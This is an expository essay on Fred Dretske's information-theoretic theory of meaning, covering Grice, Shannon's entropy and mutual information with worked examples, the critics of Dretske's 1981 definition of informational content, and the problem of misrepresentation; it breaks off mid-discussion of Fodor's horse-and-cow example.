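# Dretske's Information-Driven Control Systems: Mutual Information as a Basis for Meaning

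## Meaning, correlation and the mathematics of communication before 1981

Fred Dretske (1932–2013) was an American philosopher who tried to explain how states of a physical system can mean something. He set out his answer in two books, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and returned to it in a 1994 paper, "The explanatory role of information". He started from statistical dependence, the tendency of one thing to vary with another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. To describe that dependence precisely, he used communication theory, a branch of mathematics that came out of telephone and telegraph engineering. On his view, a mind is an information-driven control system, which governs behaviour through internal states that carry information about the surroundings. Such a state gains a meaning when learning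 gives it control of some movement because of what the state correlates with.

Philosophers had been asking since the 1870s how one thing can be about another, and engineers had a measure of information by 1948. Several people tried to connect the two before Dretske did, and his theory starts roughly from the problems they could not solve.

### Being about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief that it is raining, a fear of dogs and a memory of last summer all have this property. The word has little to do with intending to do things; an intention is just one of many states that are about something. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym. A state's *semantic content* is what it represents to be so. The belief about rain has the content that it is raining, which can be true or false. Someone who believes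 this on a dry day is mistaken, but the belief is still about rain.

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental state points toward an object and that no physical phenomenon does anything like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* shows how odd this pointing is by comparing it with ordinary relations. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano noticed this difference himself, and in a 1911 appendix he doubted whether thinking of something was a relation at all.

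A naturalist holds that minds belong to the same world that physics and biology describe. If people consist of physical parts, then some arrangement of physical parts has intentionality, and the naturalist must explain how. The explanation cannot rely on the intentionality of another mind. Printed words are about things because people use them to express thoughts, and the needle of a fuel gauge stands for the amount of petrol because designers and drivers take it to. *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind* (Winning and Bechtel, 2016) recounts John Searle's 1980 argument that any meaning in a computer's symbols, or in a signal on a wire, comes from beings with minds. Using that sort of meaning to explain the mind's intentionality would be circular.

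So the naturalist has to explain meaning using something that existed before anyone interpreted it. Correlation looks like a good candidate. *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (Adams, 2003) gives the examples of radiation that carries traces of the Big Bang across empty space, and of fingerprints on a gun that are evidence about who fired it even before a detective lifts them.

### Smoke, spots and the bell on the bus

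In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the English verb "mean." Natural meaning involves things that nobody meant, such as spots that mean measles or a budget that means a hard year. Later philosophers more often use the example of smoke meaning fire. Nonnatural meaning is the kind that words have, and Grice's examples include remarks and the three rings on a bus's bell that mean the bus is full.

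Grice offered five tests for telling the two kinds of meaning apart, and the first matters most here. The spots cannot have meant measles if the patient did not have measles. But three rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it is half empty. Two of the other tests are whether one can infer that somebody meant something by the sign, and whether one can put what it means in quotation marks, as in "the bus is full". The rings pass both tests and the spots fail them.

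Natural meaning appeals to naturalists because it does not depend on anyone recognizing it, as spots meant measles before there were doctors. Unlike a belief, however, it cannot be false. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, describes the clouds that mean rain and the smoke that means fire as the model for causal theories of mental content. He adds that those theories have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something to be so when it is not.

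Grice's own account of nonnatural meaning gives the naturalist little help with this. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have had the same effect if the man had left it lying about by accident, so on Grice's view it has no nonnatural meaning. A drawing of the same scene does have nonnatural meaning, because it persuades Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him. The account is ingenious, but it explains the meaning of words and gestures by appeal to intentions, which are themselves about things. Even if Grice was right about language, the naturalist still has to explain the intentionality of those intentions.

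Grice also argued against C. L. Stevenson's 1944 proposal that a sign means, more or less, the attitude that it tends to produce in hearers and that tends to produce it in speakers. Grice replied that people who see a man putting on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is off to a dance, yet putting on the coat does not mean this as a sentence would. And telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make him believe that Jones is tall, although tallness is no part of what the sentence means. Grice was discussing public communication, and a state inside an animal might still get its content from its causes. But the second example raises a problem there too, because anything that correlates with athletes will probably correlate with tall people as well, and the correlation alone does not determine which of them the state represents.

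### How Shannon measured dependence

Natural meaning is all or nothing, but most dependence in the world comes in degrees, and Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed how to measure it. He took the basic problem of communication to be reproducing at one place a message selected at another. An engineer has to build a line that works for whichever message the sender picks, so the design depends on the range of possible messages and the probability of each.

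The first quantity in the theory is *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain one is about an outcome when one knows only the probabilities. Shannon asked that the measure vary smoothly with the probabilities, and that among equally likely outcomes it grow with their number. He also asked that breaking a choice into stages leave the total unchanged. Take three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or toss a fair coin between the first and the rest and then, half the time, choose between the remaining two at odds of two to one. The uncertainty of the direct choice has to equal that of the coin toss plus half that of the second choice. He proved that only one formula meets all these demands, apart from a constant that fixes the unit:

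H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

To calculate the entropy of a variable X, one multiplies the probability of each possible value by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and changes the sign. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2, and a biased coin has less than 1. A source that can produce only one symbol has zero entropy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of Poe's raven, which says only "nevermore". Shannon put little weight on his proof and wrote that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications.

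*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows the value of a second variable, Y. To calculate it, one works out the entropy of X for each value of Y, using the probabilities for X given that value, and then averages the results according to how often each value of Y occurs. Where X is the message sent and Y the signal received, Shannon called this remaining uncertainty the *equivocation*.

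Shannon considered a line that transmits 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the errors would give a rate of 990 bits a second, which is too high because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. Subtracting the equivocation instead gives 919. If the noise is so heavy that the output is unrelated to the input, half the digits will still match by chance. Counting matches would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, although tossing a coin at the receiving end would do equally well. Subtracting the equivocation gives zero. Shannon also interpreted the equivocation as the capacity that a second line would need if an observer who could see both ends used it to send corrections.

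What survives the subtraction is the quantity that Shannon called the rate of transmission and that later writers call *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

### A food detector

Nothing in the formula requires a telegraph. Let X be whether there is food in front of an animal, and Y whether some detector inside the animal is on. Food is present half the time, and the detector matches the facts 90% of the time, whether food is there or not. A hundred typical occasions then look like this:

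| | Food present | Food absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on | 45 | 5 |
| Detector off | 5 | 45 |

Without the detector, the uncertainty about food is that of a fair coin, so H(X) = 1 bit. With the detector on, the probability of food is 0.9 and the probability of no food is 0.1. The entropy of that pair is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), which is 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. With the detector off the two probabilities change places and the entropy is the same. The equivocation is therefore 0.47 bits, and

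I(X;Y) = 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

where H(0.1) is shorthand for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. A flawless detector would score 1 bit and one that matched half the time would score nothing. One error in ten, in other words, costs nearly half the information. A detector that was *wrong* 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits, since its being off would be just as good a guide to food.

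Mutual information is symmetrical, so the food carries exactly as much information about the detector as the detector carries about the food. The detector is on half the time, so H(Y) = 1 bit. It is on with probability 0.9 when food is present, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the difference is again 0.53 bits. Shannon also wrote the quantity in a third form, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where the last term is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Here that gives 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53. He described the result as, in a sense, the number of bits common to the two. Aboutness, by contrast, has a direction. The animal's internal state may be about food, but a piece of food on the ground is not about the animal's internal state. A theory that builds content out of mutual information therefore needs something else to supply the direction.

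Mutual information is also an average over occasions, which makes it awkward to assign to a single state at a single time. If food becomes scarcer, so that it is present only one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.21 bits, although the detector and everything else inside the animal stay the same. When the detector comes on, the chance of food is now exactly one half, so uncertainty about food rises from 0.47 bits, which was low because food is rare, to 1 bit. Mutual information is still positive because the detector is off 82% of the time, and food is then almost certainly absent.

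A belief, by contrast, has its content on the particular occasion when it occurs. The mathematician Warren Weaver noted this mismatch in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), an explanation of the theory for general readers. He warned that the concept of information applies to "the situation as a whole" and not, as the concept of meaning would, to individual messages.

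### Meaning and the engineering problem

Shannon set meaning aside on his first page. He acknowledged that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to or correlate with physical or conceptual things, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Weaver illustrated this with a code in which one signal stands for the whole text of the King James Bible and another for the word "Yes". A choice between the two amounts to one bit if they are equally likely.

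As Miłkowski (2020) points out in *Thinking about Semantic Information*, Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem does not imply that signals carry information about nothing, since nobody would send such signals. Shannon was describing what an engineer needs, and an engineer can ignore what a message is about. Weaver thought the engineering might well be relevant to meaning, even if meaning was irrelevant to the engineering. He sorted the problems of communication into three levels (how accurately symbols arrive, how well they convey the intended meaning, and how far that meaning affects conduct) and argued that any limit on the first also limits the other two. He wrote that the mathematics had so cleared the air that one was perhaps ready "for a real theory of meaning".

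Warren Weaver had no theory of meaning, but he suggested adding a box labelled "Semantic Receiver" to Shannon's diagram of a communication system. He also wondered whether information and meaning might be like a pair of linked quantities in quantum theory, where having more of one means having less of the other.

### Minds as feedback systems

Others were more interested in control than in messages. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow analysed purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system corrects its activity in light of its results. Five years later Wiener named the study of such systems cybernetics. He observed that someone reaching for a cigarette does not will particular muscles to move, and that the movement is regulated by some measure of how much of the task remains. He supported this with cases where feedback is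 interrupted. In tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, signals from joints and tendons no longer get through the spinal cord, and the patient loses the sense of where his limbs are.

This was an advance in explaining how a physical system can pursue a goal. Adams, who worked on theories in this tradition, finds two gaps in it. Wiener dealt with amounts of information and the mathematics of oscillation, but had no account of what the signals were signals *of*. The 1943 model also required the goal to supply an input to the system. That works for a missile homing on an aeroplane, but not for a creature looking for something that is not there, a possibility Brentano had made central to the mental.

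Psychologists took up the vocabulary in the 1950s. George Miller measured limits on how much people can hold in short-term memory, and Donald Broadbent proposed that the mind has channels and filters to explain how a listener follows one conversation among several. Psychologists could now describe mental processes as working on information. Experiments on capacity did not need to explain where the content of that information came from.

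The British information theorist Donald MacKay tried to define meaning directly. At any moment, an organism is ready to do various things if various circumstances arise, and MacKay defined the meaning of a message as the selection it makes from that range of readiness. This ties meaning to behaviour without reducing it to what the organism actually does. But Miłkowski observes that the definition is very permissive, because any receiver that can respond to its messages at all counts as receiving meaningful ones. The definition also does not address truth and falsity, at least not in any straightforward way.

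Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, two philosophers of language and logic, instead developed a theory of the information in sentences. It deals with truth and logical relations, and has the odd consequence that logical truths contain no information while contradictions contain too much to be true. Its defect for a naturalist is that it presupposes a language whose sentences already have meanings. Bar-Hillel also identified a common confusion between the transmission of a statement and the event it describes, which usually have quite different probabilities. For example, the probability that a telegram will announce a flood depends on the habits of senders as well as on the river.

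By the end of the 1960s philosophers of mind were using the word "information" freely. David Armstrong described perception as a flow of information. Daniel Dennett noted that if a neuron in the optic nerve fires only when a certain pattern falls on the retina, one might call its output unambiguous "in a borrowed sense". But he held that theorists ascribe content to brain states, based on where those states originate and what behaviour they lead to, as a helpful overlay on the physical account, rather than discovering it in the brain. Adams objects that such an overlay cannot explain where content comes from, since ascribing content already requires a mind.

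Kenneth Sayre complained that both men were lax with the term, and in a 1976 book he defined it mathematically before using it. He came closest of the forerunners to Dretske's starting point. He wanted information to be the common basis of the physical and the mental, and he applied mutual information to seeing. He described the visual system as a cascade of channels from the retina to the visual cortex. When someone fixes on a penny, feedback settles the cortex into a stable pattern, and mutual information between the retinal and cortical stages stays high as long as the patterns at the two stages correspond. The cortical pattern can persist when the penny tilts or something partly covers it, which would explain why the penny still looks round.

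Sayre believed he had closed the gap between information in the engineer's sense and meaningful information. Adams thinks this was too optimistic, because Sayre did not explain how a meaningful state could be false. Sayre's example of perceiving a penny has a further difficulty. The number he uses relates the cortex to the retina, and a high value does not by itself make the cortical pattern a perception of the penny rather than of the light inside the eye.

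The same gap appears with the food detector. Another animal could have a water detector that is also right 90% of the time, in a place where there is water on half of all occasions. The mutual information is again 0.53 bits, although one state is a candidate for being about food and the other for being about water. In 1981 Dretske proposed to treat the world as the sender and the animal as the receiver, and to ask what a single signal carries about its source. He required a conditional probability of 1 for a signal to carry such information. He had inherited the question of how a quantity of information could yield a particular content, such as that there is food here, and how an animal's state could keep that content when there is no food.

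## What a signal says: informational content in 1981

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske focused on single signals, such as one footprint or one burst of nerve activity, rather than on Shannon's averages. Dretske (1983) explained why in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, using one message that his grandmother had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. We can average the number of bits the two messages carry, but a stroke and a wedding have no average, so he concluded that content cannot be averaged.

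### From how much to what

Dretske still found Shannon's theory useful. Calculating equivocation requires knowing the probability of each condition at the source given each signal. Dretske based his account of content on these conditional probabilities, which apply to individual signals.

One of the book's examples, which Chater (1989) examines at length in *Information and Information Processing*, shows why a signal's content depends on conditional probabilities as well as the number of bits. Eight employees have to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job and send the name to their manager. Shirley is in delicate health, so they agree to write "Herman" if they choose her. They choose Herman, and the manager gets a memo with his name on it. The memo cuts eight equally likely possibilities down to two, so it carries 2 bits. But "they chose Herman or Shirley" and "they chose Herman or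 Donald" are both true and both have a measure of 2 bits, so the number of bits doesn't determine which of them the memo carries. Given the memo, "Herman or Shirley" has a probability of 1 and "Herman or Donald" a probability of one half, so the memo carries the first.

Dretske generalized this into a definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

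Here s is an object at the source, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. The condition that s is F is then part of the signal's *informational content*. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol in the tank is 1. The object itself is not part of the content, because the gauge shows whether this tank has petrol in it but not which tank it is.

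The definition uses very little of Shannon's mathematics. It requires zero equivocation about one condition, given one signal, and does not mention mutual information. The food detector from the previous section, which is right 90% of the time, carries 0.53 bits about food on average. But the probability of food when it comes on is only 0.9, so under the definition it never carries the information that food is present, even when food is there. Chater thought the connection with communication theory so loose that he rebuilt the account in ordinary logic, without probabilities.

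Dretske proposed measuring the information in a single signal by taking the information generated by the condition at the source, which is log₂(1/p) for a condition of probability p, and subtracting the equivocation of that signal. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points out that this equivocation is an average over all the conditions the source might be in. When the food detector comes on, the formula therefore gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits whether there is food or the detector has made a mistake. Since the measure is the same in both cases, the definition of content has to distinguish a correct signal from a false alarm.

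### Why nothing less than 1

A probability of 1 is a severe requirement, and Dretske gave three arguments for it.

One argument for requiring a probability of 1 concerns conjunctions. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that s is both F and G, since the probability of that is only about 0.83 if the two properties are independent. Dretske found this unacceptable. Chater gives a version with lottery tickets. If the lottery is large enough, any threshold below 1 implies that merely buying a losing ticket carries the information that it will lose, so scratching off the foil adds nothing. But somebody who buys enough losing tickets does not have the information that all of them will lose, so scratching the whole pile would be informative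 even though scratching any one ticket would not.

Another argument rests on what Dretske called the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The name comes from photocopying, where a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. Dretske thought information could not flow without this principle, since it usually reaches us through a series of steps. If a probability of 0.9 were enough to carry information, the principle would fail. B might have a probability of 0.91 given C, and A a probability of 0.91 given B, while the probability of A given C is below 0.9. C would then not carry the information that A, even though each step met the threshold. The probability can fall much further in longer chains. If each domino in a row has a 99% chance of knocking over the next, the chance that the fall gets through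 69 steps is only about a half.

The remaining argument is that any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If somebody draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know just from the contents of the bag that the ball is red. Dretske asked why we should then suppose that you have the information that it is red.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes was not persuaded by the first two arguments. In *Probability and information*, one of the comments printed with the précis, he replied that a conjunction can be less certain than its parts, which is a standard fact about probability, and that people become more sceptical of a conclusion as it depends on more pieces of evidence. On the xerox principle, he replied that information decays as people pass it on, and that they expect this and allow for it. Chater adds that one could set a new threshold for each situation, low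 enough to be useful and high enough to avoid trouble, but one would have to know in advance which calculations one was going to make.

These replies seem right but limited. The arguments from conjunction and copying show that a looser notion of information would obey different rules, but they don't show that no such notion exists. The case for the strict definition therefore rests mainly on the bag of balls example and on the link between information and knowledge.

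Dretske wanted that link to be very tight, because he defined knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. If Jimmy's twin brother Johnny might be the one coming through the door, you cannot see that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early. On Dretske's account, information causes a belief when the features of the signal that carry the information are the ones that produce the belief. For example, a friend might arrange to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You know he has arrived if that pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock would have convinced you, even if your belief is true.

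Defining knowledge this way gives good reason to require a probability of 1, but a theory of meaning less obviously needs that requirement. An animal's internal state might be about food even if the animal can never know that food is there, and many later theories of content drop the requirement.

### What the receiver knows

The book explains the role of k with a guessing game. A peanut is under one of four shells. Before you join in, I turn over shells 1 and 2 and find them empty, but I do not tell you. We then turn over shell 3 together, and it is also empty. This observation cuts my possibilities from two to one, which is 1 bit, and carries the information for me that the peanut is under shell 4. You still do not know where the peanut is, because your possibilities have only gone from four to three, which is about 0.42 bits.

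The second half of the definition excludes trivial information by requiring the probability to be below 1 given k alone. If the probability that the sun will rise is already 1, it is still 1 given that Johnny forgot his homework. Without this requirement, his forgetting would carry the information that the sun will rise. Jäger (2004) points out an awkward consequence in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*. If you see Jenny coming and then hear her voice, her voice does not carry the information that she is there, because you already know it.

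Dretske's account may also be circular, since he explains knowledge in terms of information but mentions knowledge in his definition of information. He replied that one can remove the knowledge term k by applying the definition repeatedly. What I know about shells 1 and 2 came from earlier signals. If those relied on still earlier knowledge, one can go back further, until one reaches signals whose content depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked this out in detail. Chater would leave knowledge out of the definition. In his view, what the two players know only determines whether a theorist should describe the peanut's position as a source with two possible states or with four.

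### Nesting, law and truth

A signal generally carries many pieces of information. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, a parallelogram and not a circle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske called this relation *nesting*. One piece of information is nested in a second when the condition described by the second carries the first. Linguistic meaning is much more selective. Herman's statement that he won't come to the party means only that he won't come, though his saying so may carry the information that he dislikes the host or can speak English.

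Dretske also required the connection between signal and source to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be at the same temperature, because its reading would change with the temperature of its own room, whatever the temperature next door. In another of his examples, C happens by pure chance to dial D's number whenever A dials B's. D's phone then rings every time A dials B, but Dretske denied that the ringing carries any information about A, because a chance match does not change the probabilities.

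This shows that he did not mean observed frequencies by "probability", because mutual information computed from a log of those phone calls would show a perfect dependence. On Dretske's reading, which the book eventually states as an interpretation of the definition, a probability of 1 means that a law rules out the signal's occurring without the condition. Scarantino objects that laws are even rarer than perfect correlations if they have to hold everywhere and mention no particular individuals. By 1988 Dretske required only some condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why the correlation persists.

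This definition implies that information is always true, because anything with a probability of 1 given the signal must be so. Dretske welcomed this consequence, writing that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But being true is not enough to make something information. In a later essay, *The Metaphysics of Information*, Dretske gives the example of a stopped clock, which shows the right time twice a day but from which nobody can learn the time. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about quantum electrodynamics could assert every proposition on the subject along with its negation. Half of these assertions would be true, but nobody would learn anything from them.

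In this respect information is like Grice's natural meaning. Both existed before anyone could interpret them, and Dretske called information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

### How far this gets towards belief

Informational content already has one of the peculiar features of thought. A person can believe that a man is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if Susan's husband is her cousin. Similarly, suppose that every sphere in some region happens to be made of plastic, although no law requires it. A state in an animal's brain may depend on an object's being spherical without depending on its being plastic. The state then carries the information that the object is a sphere but not that it is plastic.

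So a purely physical relation can distinguish between two properties of exactly the same objects. This partly answers the problem of the athlete and the tall man from the discussion of Grice. Dretske concluded that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have a degree of intentionality, and that people have more of it and use the information they receive differently.

When a law guarantees that anything F is also G, a signal that carries the information that s is F must also carry the information that s is G. But a person can believe that s is F without believing that s is G. Cohen's *Information and Content* shows that the difficulty gets worse when Dretske tries to select a single semantic content from everything a signal carries. Dretske chose the piece of information that is not nested in any other. This gives a sensible answer for the figure, since being a rectangle is nested in being a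 square but not the reverse. But if a law makes p and q occur only together, each is nested in the other, so neither can be the content. Cohen notes that this leaves, at best, the vague content "p or q".

The other shortfall is that information, unlike belief, cannot be false. A belief therefore cannot simply be a state that carries the information it is about. Dretske answered that a state can acquire the role of carrying some information through learning, and then fail to carry it.

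### Is the probability ever 1?

The definition can help explain the mind only if some signals meet it, and Suppes doubted that more than a few do. An admiring reviewer had illustrated the account with a Geiger counter whose click carries the information that a radioactive source has emitted an alpha ray. Suppes called the example artificial, because real counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there is none, and experimenters routinely report a counter's efficiency. Dretske had written that nobody hesitates to say that an attendant who reads a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answered that the most the attendant could know was the reading. Mathematicians and physicists have been developing a theory of error since the eighteenth century precisely because measurements always scatter around the true value.

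He thought ordinary usage supported his view as well. When a lawyer is on holiday and his office has some details of his travel plans, the office has information about where he is, even though it can only say that he is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast.

Dretske reluctantly allows for signals of this kind. He describes a source with four equally likely states and a signal that raises the probability of one of them, B, to 0.8. The signal carries about 1 bit, but no statement about which state the source is in both matches that amount and has a probability of 1. He says the best one can do is call the signal's content "probably B", but he is not sure this makes sense, because being probably in a state is hardly another state a thing can be in.

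Chater showed that an imperfect signal can meet the definition if we describe the source in terms of chances. Suppose a blue die has one spot on five faces and six spots on the other, and a red die has the reverse. If you see me pick the blue die, you cannot tell that it will land on 1, but the probability that it has a five-in-six chance of doing so is 1. Similarly, a click from a Geiger counter might carry the information that there is a 95% chance of a particle. This gives imperfect signals a content, but that content is about chances rather than particles, whereas a frog that snaps at a fly presumably has a state about the fly.

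Dretske's main reply was that critics were counting possibilities that should be ignored. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, and a prankster or a god could interfere. Communication engineers ignore such possibilities when they call the instrument a noiseless channel. They have to, because measuring how two things vary together requires holding other things fixed. Dretske called this fixed background the *channel conditions*. If every conceivable breakdown counts, everything is noise and nothing carries information. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty. No refrigerator is empty if dust and molecules count as things, but that is no reason to stop using the word. Similarly, a healthy man at a football game might in some sense be hallucinating it, but the probability of that is zero for the purpose of working out what he can learn by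 sight.

The reply works well against freak events but less well against the ordinary mistakes that concerned Suppes. In the case of a doorbell, Dretske treated sound wiring and the absence of button-pressing demons as channel conditions, but Scarantino mentions a more ordinary problem, children who ring the bell and run away. Where such children are around, the bell still carries the information that somebody pressed the button, but not that there is a visitor at the door. A signal's content often shrinks in this way towards whatever is closest to the receiver, whereas an animal generally needs to know about things farther away.

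Measurement error is even harder to put into the background, because no one can identify a cause, such as a weak spring or a prankster, behind each small deviation and stipulate that it is absent. Giving the boiler gauge a tolerance, so that it carries only the information that the pressure lies within three standard errors of the reading, doesn't solve the problem. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the pressure lies in that range is 0.997, and no finite tolerance raises it to 1.

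### Who fixes the background?

When a channel condition does exclude an error, one can ask who decided to exclude it. Suppose the food detector is always right in daylight and no better than a coin toss at dusk, and that a fifth of all occasions fall at dusk. Overall, it is right 90% of the time, as before. With the same facts about the animal, the detector carries the information that food is present if daylight is a channel condition, but not if the light counts as one of the things that vary.

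Chater regards this as a general feature of information. A coin has the same mass whether a physicist treats it as a point or as a disc, but how much information its fall generates, and what a shout of "Heads!" carries about it, depend on which possibilities the theorist includes in the description. He accuses Dretske of writing as though there were one correct description. That is a little harsh, because Dretske admits in the précis that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition. He argued that our concept of knowledge contains the same element, so information is no more arbitrary or pragmatic than the concept he was using it to explain.

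Jäger raises another objection to this defence. If the sight of an animal makes it certain that the animal is a zebra, it also makes it certain that the animal is not a cleverly painted mule. If that was less than certain beforehand, the sight carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule. By the same reasoning, the sight of your own hands carries the information that there is a material world. Dretske thought this absurd, since no signal could rule out every imaginable deception.

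One way to avoid this problem is to appeal to channel conditions. If the background already gives deception a probability of zero, the signal cannot raise the probability that there is no deception, so it does not carry that information. But Dretske also thought the sceptic was partly right, which Jäger takes to mean that the probability of deception, given what we know, is above zero. These two probabilities are hard to reconcile unless we assign zero because we have decided to ignore the possibility of deception.

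What information a signal carries therefore depends on a choice of which channel conditions to treat as fixed, but it is not simply up to whoever is describing the system. Once the conditions are fixed, whether the probability is 1 does not depend on what anyone wants. Some choices are also mistaken, such as treating daylight as fixed for an animal that feeds at dusk. Less clear cases leave room for judgement, and there the describer's interests can decide whether a signal carries a piece of information.

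A theory of knowledge can probably accept that, for the reason Dretske gave, but it is more of a problem for a theory of how minds arise. If a brain state carries the information that there is food only because a scientist chose to study the animal in daylight, then part of its content comes from the scientist's mind, and the explanation is circular. Avoiding this would require the animal's own circumstances to fix the background: where it lives, what it needs, and the conditions in which it learned to respond.

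## Learning and the problem of error, 1981 to 1986

A state can carry the information that there is food only if there is food, but beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief needs more than information. In the last part of his 1981 book, Dretske argued that a type of state can have the role of carrying certain information, even though particular states of that type sometimes fail to carry it. His model was a map, on which a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is any, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless map-maker prints blue over dry land, the patch carries no information about water, but it still means that there is water there because it belongs to a type of mark with that role.

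People give blue ink its role by convention, but no one assigns roles to neurons. Dretske proposed that brain structures acquire such roles when a creature learns a concept.

### Forming a concept

Dretske's account of learning begins with the difference between seeing something and recognizing it. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view, he argued, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28 of them, but you did not count, and you have no belief about the exact number. When you see a red apple next to an orange in a white bowl, your experience carries information about the apple's colour and size and about the orange. Your belief that it is an apple leaves all of that out. He compared the experience to a photograph of an apple and the belief to the statement that it is an apple, and called these two ways of holding information *analog* and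 *digital*. *Digitalization* is the step from analog to digital, in which a system extracts one piece of information from a richer experience and drops the rest.

Dretske thought that a system recognizes something only once it has discarded the surplus information it receives. A program that recognizes the letter A has to ignore the size, slant and colour of each A and produce the same internal structure for all of them. If it passed along everything it received, it would not be responding to what the different A's have in common. A small child probably sees a daisy as well as her father does, but she may see it only as a flower, because she has not yet learned to extract the information that it is a daisy.

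To teach a child what a bird is, we show her birds and things that are not birds, and tell her when she gets it right. Eventually something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske called this a miracle and did not try to explain how it happens. Suppose the child then sees an airplane and says "bird." The airplane has triggered an instance of a structure that developed to encode the information that something is a bird. This instance doesn't carry that information, but it still has the content that the thing is a bird, so the child has a false belief.

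Dretske also had to explain why a concept picks out one condition when the training signals carried information about several. By natural law, water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample from which a child learns the concept of water also carries the information that oxygen is present, yet she does not acquire a concept of oxygen. Dretske answered that the concept's content depends on which properties of the signals cause her to respond. We can find out by giving her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she doesn't call them water, she has not become sensitive to the presence of oxygen.

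This test distinguishes some contents that lawful dependence alone cannot, but only when there are samples that have one property and lack the other. Every sample of water is H₂O, so the test cannot distinguish a concept of water from a concept of H₂O. It also creates a difficulty for Dretske's account of error. If the child's refusal to call rust "water" shows that her "water" concept is not of oxygen, then her willingness to call an airplane "bird" seems to show that her "bird" concept is not simply of birds.

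### Nineteen horses and a cow

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made responses like the one to the airplane into the standard objection to theories of this kind. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) discussed Dretske and Dennis Stampe, who had both worked at the University of Wisconsin on the idea that a state represents what causes it. He thought something like this approach was the best hope for explaining intentionality, but he argued that causal theories have trouble separating what gives a state its content from what makes it true. He observed that correlations can be strong or weak, but that there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, then every reliable cause is part of its meaning, and the state is true whenever any of those causes is present.

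An example with numbers makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a state in an animal's brain is meant to represent horses. On 100 occasions the animal encounters 19 horses, all of which trigger the state, and one cow in the dark, which triggers it as well. On the other 80 occasions there is neither a horse nor a cow in the dark, and the state stays off. There are then two candidates for its content:

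| Candidate content | Probability when the state is on | Mutual information with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.95 | 0.64 bits |
| Horse or cow in the dark | 1 | 0.72 bits |

The state is on 20 times in 100 and off the other 80, so its entropy is 0.72 bits. It is on exactly when there is a horse or a cow in the dark. Knowing whether this condition holds therefore removes all uncertainty about the state, so their mutual information is also 0.72 bits, the most any condition could have with this state.

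For "horse", the initial uncertainty is H(0.19), or 0.70 bits. When the state is off, there is certainly no horse. When it is on, there is no horse one time in 20, which leaves H(0.05), or 0.29 bits, of uncertainty. The state is on a fifth of the time, so the average equivocation is 0.2 × 0.29, or 0.06 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 bits.

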